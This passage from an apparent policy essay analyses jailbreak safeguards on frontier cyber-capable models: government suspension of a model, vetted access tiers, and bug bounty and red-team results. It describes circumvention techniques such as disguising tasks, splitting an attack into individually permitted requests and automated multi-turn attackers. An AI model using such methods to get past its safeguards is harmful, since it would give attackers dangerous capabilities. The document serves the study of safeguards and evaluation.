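that is, if it unlocks at least one task that the restricted model can do and widely available models can't. If Anthropic's comparison is right, everything in the Amazon report fell within $W$. Kahn likewise notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, didn't unlock Mythos's most potent ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into an attack on its own.

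The weakness in this defence is that testers see only part of $J$. The Amazon researchers worked with known and planted flaws, so their test could hardly have shown whether the same disguise would get Fable 5 to find a flaw that weaker models miss. It might, because a classifier can't determine in advance how subtle the flaws in a piece of code are. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in the report, so it doesn't settle the harder cases. A better test would use the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos-level models can find, and check whether the safeguards still let the answer through.

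Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but one may need a skilled operator and elaborate supporting software while the other needs neither. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom mjtsai also quotes, thought Fable 5's main advance was that it needed less sophisticated software around it, more than any gain in raw analytical ability. A jailbreak could then help unskilled attackers considerably even if it enabled no tasks that were new to experts. The comparison with weaker models should therefore include how much effort each one takes, as well as whether it succeeds.

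These objections justify caution about a new jailbreak, but they don't show that every jailbreak defeats the case for release. The safeguards are meant to keep the public from getting the capabilities that Mythos 5 adds to those of existing tools. If a jailbreak provides some of those capabilities, or credibly might and the developer can't quickly rule it out, that is a reason to withdraw the model until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. When tests show that a jailbreak gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere with the same effort, withdrawing the model from everyone does little for security.

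On 12 June, the government could reasonably have said that it was in the middle case and needed time to investigate. That would have supported a short pause ending in a defined test. The order it issued was a poor fit for that purpose and for Sacks's own argument. It covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the relevant safeguards lifted and gained nothing from a jailbreak of Fable 5. It also sorted users by nationality, so under its terms an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. The public lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

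That mismatch added to doubts about the government's motives. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. The doubts are a reason not to treat the order as evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous, though they don't affect whether the argument for withdrawal is sound.

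### What has replaced case-by-case decisions

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, as long as it came with a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. AI Village, which had helped to draft the open letter, took a similar position in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). It accepted that states have a right to regulate AI companies and asked for a more grounded and transparent process.

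Some government review existed before the episode. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it would evaluate before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to set up a more systematic review.

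The order called for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capabilities, and a voluntary framework under which the government and trusted partners could get access up to 30 days before release. 高 (2026) explained in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the order also said the framework was not to be read as a mandatory licensing or approval scheme. The White House said in early August that the framework was complete. Forlini (2026) reported that it showed companies the details but had no plans to publish them. It still hadn't published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

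Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework leaves out models with openly available weights. So it doesn't cover the models whose safeguards any user can remove. This also matters for judging jailbreaks, because every capable open model adds to what attackers can get without a jailbreak.

If the government keeps its threshold secret, developers can't design safeguards to meet it, and outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the restrictions on Anthropic. A coalition from both left and right called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies got.

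The arrangement may also not be fully voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. Events in June support her view. The government suspended Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied.

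As part of its return, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity. These commitments make another surprise less likely, but they don't specify what kind of jailbreak would lead the government to suspend a model again.

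On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They voluntarily committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which leaves them largely to police themselves.

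No public rule yet settles the dispute between Sacks and Anthropic. The known parts of the August framework cover testing a model's hacking ability before release, while the Fable 5 dispute was about a flaw in the safeguards found after release. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but it doesn't bind the government. If someone jailbreaks another Mythos-level model, officials could again decide for themselves whether the flaw is serious enough to take the model offline.

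## The case for giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users

If officials and developers can't agree on which jailbreaks are serious, developers can reduce the harm jailbreaks could do by keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from anonymous users. Supporters of vetted access argue that developers shouldn't rely on a filter alone when anyone can attack it and open a new account after a ban. They want developers to check who users are before unblocking the riskiest work for them.

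Anthropic came close to this view in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, a week before it released Fable 5. It wrote that releasing Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. Releasing Fable 5 didn't quite contradict this, because Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and it gave up much of the precision in the classifiers it launched with the model.

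### From structured access to a layer among others

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed letting people use an AI system at arm's length, within limits that the developer sets and can enforce. Some limits govern who may use the system and for what. Others stop users from copying or retraining it to escape those rules, which is why Shevlane preferred online services to downloads.

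Shevlane mainly argued that developers can't release know-how selectively. When instructions have both good and bad uses, "there exists no sweet spot" because people know either too little to use the technology or enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, so users either couldn't get replies or found substitute code online and could use the full chatbot. An online service lets the developer offer a capability without revealing the design, and tell users apart by their logins.

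Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses, which leaves attackers fewer places to attack. It combines vetting with refusal training, monitoring and protection of the model weights. Even with vetting, the plan includes having red-teamers attack the finished safeguards with advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the defences.

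### Project Glasswing and its successors

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June it added about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could lead to catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

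The early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wanted to give them a head start because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. But a head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws in that time, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck.

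Two hundred organisations is also very few, since Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands will need the most advanced cyber tools. It has therefore moved from choosing partners to taking applications. OpenAI took a similar approach earlier. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), it said that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to rely on identity checks and objective criteria, automated over time, and aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

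The table gives the terms for cybersecurity work in late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | Who can qualify | What the developer asks for | What it unblocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, a statement that organisations have certain account protections | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real |
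| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking it, with up to 75 users | Evidence such as certifications, accreditation or past test reports, plus a statement that they run background checks and control their devices | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government, and evidence of authority to test such systems | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems |
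| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults who apply as individuals | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Stronger verification and access controls, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Penetration testing and exploit development, on both Astra models and on specialised cyber models |

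An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. Applicants provide a government ID and, if asked, a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to any Mythos model. The checks on each user have become lighter as the programme has grown, and Anthropic compensates by lifting fewer restrictions at this level.

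*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as ones for chained exploits or ways around a login, for users in different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue made little difference because it removed only the outer filters, and the model's own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%, but users must pass Daybreak Red's stricter check to get access to it.

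OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations. According to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and someone responsible for watching for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weaponisation. Anthropic at first limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models while it built an access programme with the US government, as it explained in *Expanding support for scientists*. It now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists.

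### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government also used vetting to delay a whole product. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name. OpenAI described them only as trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government, so outsiders couldn't tell why they had qualified.

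The partners used the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with its safeguards still on. OpenAI warned in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the safeguards might block some legitimate work, and it wanted to learn from the partners how often that happened. It also said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. According to The Decoder, the Commerce Department approved a public launch after CAISI ran more tests. OpenAI began the rollout on 9 July.

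The preview gave testers 13 more days before the public could attack the safeguards. After that, anyone could use the same model, so limiting early access to partners delayed the need for jailbreak resistance but did not reduce it. The case for a staged release therefore depends on what developers and testers find and fix during the delay.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Shevlane mentioned that a developer that doesn't want its model to give medical diagnoses could vet users or remove medical text from the training data. A stronger form of the case for vetting would apply the second method to weapons, so that the public model lacks the dangerous capability altogether. Developers can filter out dangerous documents before training or try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. If either method works, neither jailbreaking the public model nor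 stealing its weights would give someone the capability.

Shah and colleagues considered it ideal to remove dangerous capabilities from a model, but wrote in 2025 that unlearning had "so far remained elusive technically" and might damage too many beneficial uses. Trying to hold back one capability can also weaken others. For example, OpenAI first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it thought they would write less convincing fake news. The smaller versions did write less convincing fake news, but Shevlane points out that they were also worse at everything else.

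Anthropic relies on safeguards rather than removing dangerous capabilities from its latest models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, so the public version contains the advanced biology capabilities that its safeguards block. This is only weak evidence that removal fails, because Anthropic also wants to sell those capabilities to vetted scientists, and with removal it would need to train and run a second model for them.

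Removing dangerous knowledge from a model should work better for biology than for cybersecurity. A novice who wants to make a known pathogen needs specialised facts that most users never ask about, and a filter has some chance of finding the training documents that contain them. Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. OpenAI says that improvements in coding by AI agents have direct implications for cybersecurity, and Shah and colleagues note that models can learn from a large amount of public material about attacks. Removing enough to prevent a model from writing exploits would probably also make it worse at debugging.

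Even in biology, removing facts from a model has limits. A user could paste the missing facts into the prompt, or a model with web search could look them up. A capable model might also work some of them out. Removal therefore seems most useful against novices who don't know what to look for, and least useful against experts designing something new, who need the model's reasoning more than the facts it knows.

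### Who gets through the checks

An identity check stops an attacker who can't produce convincing documents. It is less effective against someone with real documents and a clean record, because a passport doesn't show what its holder plans to do. Anthropic's higher tiers ask for more, such as certifications or a year in business, which are slow and expensive to fake. But organisations only have to attest to their internal controls, so those protections depend partly on their honesty.

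Someone who steals a vetted user's account avoids the identity check. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Anthropic lets organisations with Defense Access use API keys that last up to seven days, but will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Seven days is a long time when the strongest models can break into a test network in less than a day, although Defense Access doesn't unblock that kind of attack.

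Insiders are harder still, because they pass every check honestly. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each of $N$ people has the same independent chance $p$ of misusing their access or losing it to a thief within a year, the chance of at least one such case is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose $p$ is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 users, the chance is about 10%. With 15,000 users (200 organisations with 75 each), it is about 78%. The rate is invented, but it illustrates why a programme for hundreds of thousands of organisations can't rely on vetting as heavily as one for 50. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations approved for Mythos Preview become "high-value targets", and he wanted continuous compliance checks after approval.

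Developers can also monitor what approved users do. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of users in its cyber programme so that it can do this, but it exempts some organisations that already had zero data retention. OpenAI warned in April that it might know less about who is using its models, and why, when customers reach them through other companies' platforms. An attacker would do best to steal access from a customer that the developer can't monitor closely.

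Even perfect identity checks wouldn't show whether a security test is authorised, because permission depends on the target. The request alone often doesn't show it either. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their authorisation. Both companies largely rely on customers to report this truthfully, so a vetted tester who turned against a former client could keep sending much the same requests.

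Stricter checks would catch more of these people, but would also shut out more defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Even skilled independent researchers can't apply for the top tiers at either company. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has at least two certified testers and a recent report or client reference.

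Shevlane anticipated the objection that this puts too much power in the hands of companies with something to sell, and proposed that governments or independent bodies set the standards, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. The US government has since become involved, but mostly case by case. It helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access and approved the partners for GPT-5.6. OpenAI declined to name the companies in the first group it gave full access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026), so a rejected applicant has little to compare its case with.

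### How much still depends on jailbreak resistance

Vetted access makes the public safeguards easier to design. Once professional testers can get exploits through vetted access, the developer can block exploit requests from everyone else with less disruption to legitimate work. The developer also no longer needs a classifier to identify which anonymous users are testers.

Giving dangerous capabilities only to vetted users doesn't make jailbreak safeguards any less important. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would make the identity checks on Mythos 5.2 largely pointless. OpenAI's separate cyber models have the same problem. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did best on a harder one under its standard limits. The largest measured difference between the two models was in how often they refused. Someone who got past Sol's refusals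 would therefore have much of the capability that Daybreak Red was meant to control.

Approved users face safeguards too. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and its biology safeguards still apply to people with cyber access. A jailbreak could let someone with Defense Access do work reserved for a higher tier. But the developer would know whose account was used, which should deter people who applied under their own names.

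Vetting users can replace safeguards against public jailbreaks only when the public can't use the model at all, as with Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since found a compromise that gives people a model's results without letting them prompt it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Users can't ask it for an exploit and have much less opportunity to jailbreak it, but an attacker could still submit code that other people also run and use the list of flaws against them.

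Starting with Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also let the public use its Fable models to find software flaws, which was previously limited to vetted users, but not to develop exploits for them. The classifiers now have to distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting it without knowing who the user is.

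## How hard it has been to find a universal jailbreak

Identity checks protect the riskiest capabilities only while nobody has a universal jailbreak of the public models. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders money to find one, and have built AI systems to search for them. In the main tests that the companies ran or commissioned, people found one clear universal jailbreak, in February 2025. OpenAI's automated searches have found others.

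The table lists the tests that relied mainly on human attackers, using figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| System under attack | Attackers | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Constitutional Classifiers (results published February 2025) | 183 active participants in an invited bug bounty | More than 3,000 hours over two months | None |
| Updated classifiers (February 2025) | 339 participants in a public demonstration | About 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chat exchanges in a week | One, plus one borderline |
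| Second-generation classifiers (2026) | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | None |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's (up to 5 June 2026) | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | None, but two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Fable 5 (up to 5 June 2026) | Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Trajectory Labs, a contractor | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | None |
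| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Four private red-teaming firms | No hours published | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

### The prototype and the public demonstration

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could use any jailbreak technique. The more questions they got the model to answer, the more they earned, up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

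To succeed, a participant had to get answers to all ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody did. When the researchers required roughly the same detail as an unguarded model would give, no participant had more than six successful answers.

The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

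One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it relied on the software error that delayed cut-offs, so the researchers didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then trained the more practical version that cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak prompts to 4.4%. An average like this doesn't show whether any one method worked on many different questions.

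On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make an updated system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days later it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. All 339 participants passed the first level. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

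Anthropic decided that one of the four, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline because the participant had fed in parts of the last answer and changed the method considerably for some questions. The other two entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

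All four methods were good enough for someone who wanted only those eight answers. But a person with a universal jailbreak could probably ask a ninth question straight away, while someone without one might have to start again.

The prototype held and the later version fell, but that doesn't mean the later version was easier to jailbreak. Several other things had changed:

- The prototype blocked many more harmless requests, which left attackers less room to disguise harmful ones.
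- The demonstration had eight questions instead of ten, all on chemical weapons.
- An automatic grader told participants in the demonstration whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much slower and harder.
- Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, so participants could keep working on the same weaknesses. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses they found.
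- The demonstration had almost twice as many participants, who may have tried a wider range of ideas.

Any of these differences could have affected the result. To compare the two versions properly, Anthropic would have had to give similar attackers the same questions, grading and time. Faults in the automatic grader matter less, since Anthropic calculated that correcting them would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

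### Larger rewards and stronger classifiers

Anthropic later offered a bounty of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic again asked for methods that could help people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Red-teamers then made 198,000 attempts against the second-generation classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. That is about 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest rate Anthropic had measured for any of its techniques. The rate is useful for comparing similar tests, but it depends on how people attack. A red-teamer who sends a thousand slight variations of a failed prompt lowers the rate without testing the safeguards much further.

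In April 2026, OpenAI announced its own $25,000 reward for the first universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that the bounty covered only the model in the desktop version of Codex, with testing from 28 April to 27 July. To win, a single prompt had to get answers to all five of the bounty's questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. This limit on the method was stricter than Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, which also includes automated methods that write a different prompt for each question, but OpenAI required fewer answers.

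A reward of this size might pay for a few weeks of a specialist's time. These bounties are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded team could achieve in a year, especially if it did not plan to report what it found.

### Fable 5 before release

Anthropic's red-teaming of Fable 5 focused on cybersecurity. Attackers had to get the model to answer questions and also complete tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once.

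Anthropic expected its classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is more concrete than "considerable time and effort", but a modest goal for a model that will be on sale for months. The goal makes sense only if the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly, which Anthropic says it will do if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

The security company Gray Swan ran the two bug bounties with Anthropic. In the public one, people attacked Opus 4.8 protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a very similar probe, so none of the 100,000 attempts targeted Fable 5 itself. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed an approach tailored to the task. Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 and found nothing. Anthropic then continued that work at an hourly rate, partly because the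 contest was so difficult that participants might have lost interest.

Participants could write their own system prompts and use other AI models, as long as the key intellectual work came from the model under attack. But they had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Real attackers might not face these limits.

Anthropic's automated attacker was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a task. It could rewind and break the task into smaller pieces. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives its success rate as 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Its success rate against Opus 4.7 was 73%.

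This comparison is especially useful because the same attacker tried the same kind of tasks on each model. But some of the improvement probably came from Fable 5's wider safety margin, which would have blocked the attacker more often even if the classifiers were no better at recognising harm. Anthropic also cautioned that most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. It said it hadn't yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in its production system.

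Outside specialists made more progress than bounty participants. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The company had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but none worked on other tasks. It spent roughly another five days applying an existing jailbreak technique, which produced some single answers and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

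Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. ALICE found that the classifiers were inconsistent about borderline requests, but couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks.

Single answers seem much easier to get than complete attacks. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single cyber questions within hours, but after about two more days they still couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks. 10a Labs offered a possible reason, having found that the classifiers recognised an attack's overall pattern once enough of its pieces appeared together. A longer task gives them more pieces to recognise.

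Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, which complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. An attacker who only copies jailbreaks from the internet would therefore probably fail.

### Pliny's claim after the launch

Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said a method using several AI agents had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

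Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny hadn't jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to keep answering after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It also said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. The company reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

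Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Getting a model to discuss psychological manipulation after it has refused is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but Fable 5's new classifiers don't cover that subject. A leaked system prompt is also weak evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic later excluded such leaks from its definition of a cyber jailbreak and pointed out that it publishes its system prompts.

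The chemistry and cybersecurity outputs matter more, because the classifiers are supposed to block dangerous help in those fields. Pliny's public evidence was a set of screenshots, and Anthropic responded with its own assessment of them. Screenshots can show that a model discussed a topic, but proving that a jailbreak is universal requires detailed, correct answers to a range of questions that the safeguards should have blocked. Pliny's evidence, as SecurityWeek described it, doesn't prove that. Anthropic's review can't completely rule out a universal jailbreak either, since the company would have to recognise a successful jailbreak to find it in its records.

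On 30 June, after also reviewing the Amazon researchers' technique, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that expert researchers were still looking for one. It opened a HackerOne programme for people to submit cyber jailbreaks of the model, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The September system cards

On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This statement is narrower than the one in June. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal on a highly capable model and also easy to find and turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took months to find and stayed secret might get a lower rating.

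The tests of Fable 5.1 found no universal jailbreak, but they showed that it can be hard to decide what counts as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs tried to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws and reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was ordinary patching, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into requests that were each permitted, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. When they stated the goal, the safeguards blocked them.

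Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In each of the other four, the testers got one only with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps for turning the material into a weapon. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but this expectation is not a test result. A count of jailbreaks would leave out all four exploits, because Fable 5.1 answered only requests that its rules permit.

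The other contractors found less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use. In 24 tests on code with known flaws, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic's rules allow. It did not get the model to produce a working exploit.

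Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker again and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Between the two runs, it had removed two tasks, added seven, improved the isolation of the test environment and switched to a newer model for detecting cheating. It reran the earlier models under the new conditions, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can be compared fairly, but the new scores are not comparable with the 5.4% from June.

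OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, relies more heavily on automated search. OpenAI had previously used such searches to find universal jailbreaks for its own safeguards, and it strengthened GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards against them.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations and searched for new methods. The known cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. The search for new methods did find more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing, but it didn't report how widely these jailbreaks worked.

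One measured part of this effort used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, of computing on a single Nvidia A100, an older chip. This includes the computing used to run the model under attack, but not the attacking models. OpenAI's attackers could read GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider with equally good methods would probably need to search longer.

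The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra had less access than OpenAI's own team but more than a customer. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid, and then how much it reduced the model's abilities. The second check is sensible because a jailbreak that leaves the model too impaired to write an exploit is of little use to an attacker. But it also means that some jailbreaks may have got through even if none qualified.

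OpenAI also tested the models without their outer safeguards, using a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts on severe biological risks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. To check that GPT-6 Astra hadn't just learned to refuse one attacking model's style of prompt, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, refused 81.3% and 73.0% of the same prompts.

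### How much the cost has risen

The hours of human effort don't show that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find. Participants in the 2025 demonstration took about 3,700 hours in total to produce one clear example. Each later test in the table with a published number of hours involved less than half as many, so participants might have found nothing even if the safeguards had been no stronger. The later tests also covered different subjects and used different rules.

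Tests that use the same attacker on several systems are better evidence. Anthropic's automated attacker did far worse against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, and red-teamers had less success against the exchange classifier than against the pair of classifiers it replaced. Both results suggest that jailbreaks in general have become harder to find. But universal jailbreaks were too rare in these tests to reliably estimate how hard they are to find.

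The increase is clearest for casual attackers. Publicly known jailbreaks failed against Fable 5 in the tests, and even the specialists at Trajectory Labs needed days to adapt a method that worked on one difficult task. A person with no special skill would now have to get a new method from someone else or do research that most participants in these bounties couldn't complete.

The measured part of OpenAI's search would cost about $200,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour. A criminal group or a state could afford that, but it would also need good attack methods and a way to keep its accounts from being banned during the search. The cost may fall, too. OpenAI says its newer automated attackers use computing power more efficiently, and outsiders will probably build better ones as the models available to them improve.

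## How protection differs between developers and why the weakest model matters

Anthropic and OpenAI ran or commissioned most of the tests described so far, and they tested their own models. An attacker can choose any model on the market, including ones from developers that have put much less work into safeguards.

### How much expert effort different models take

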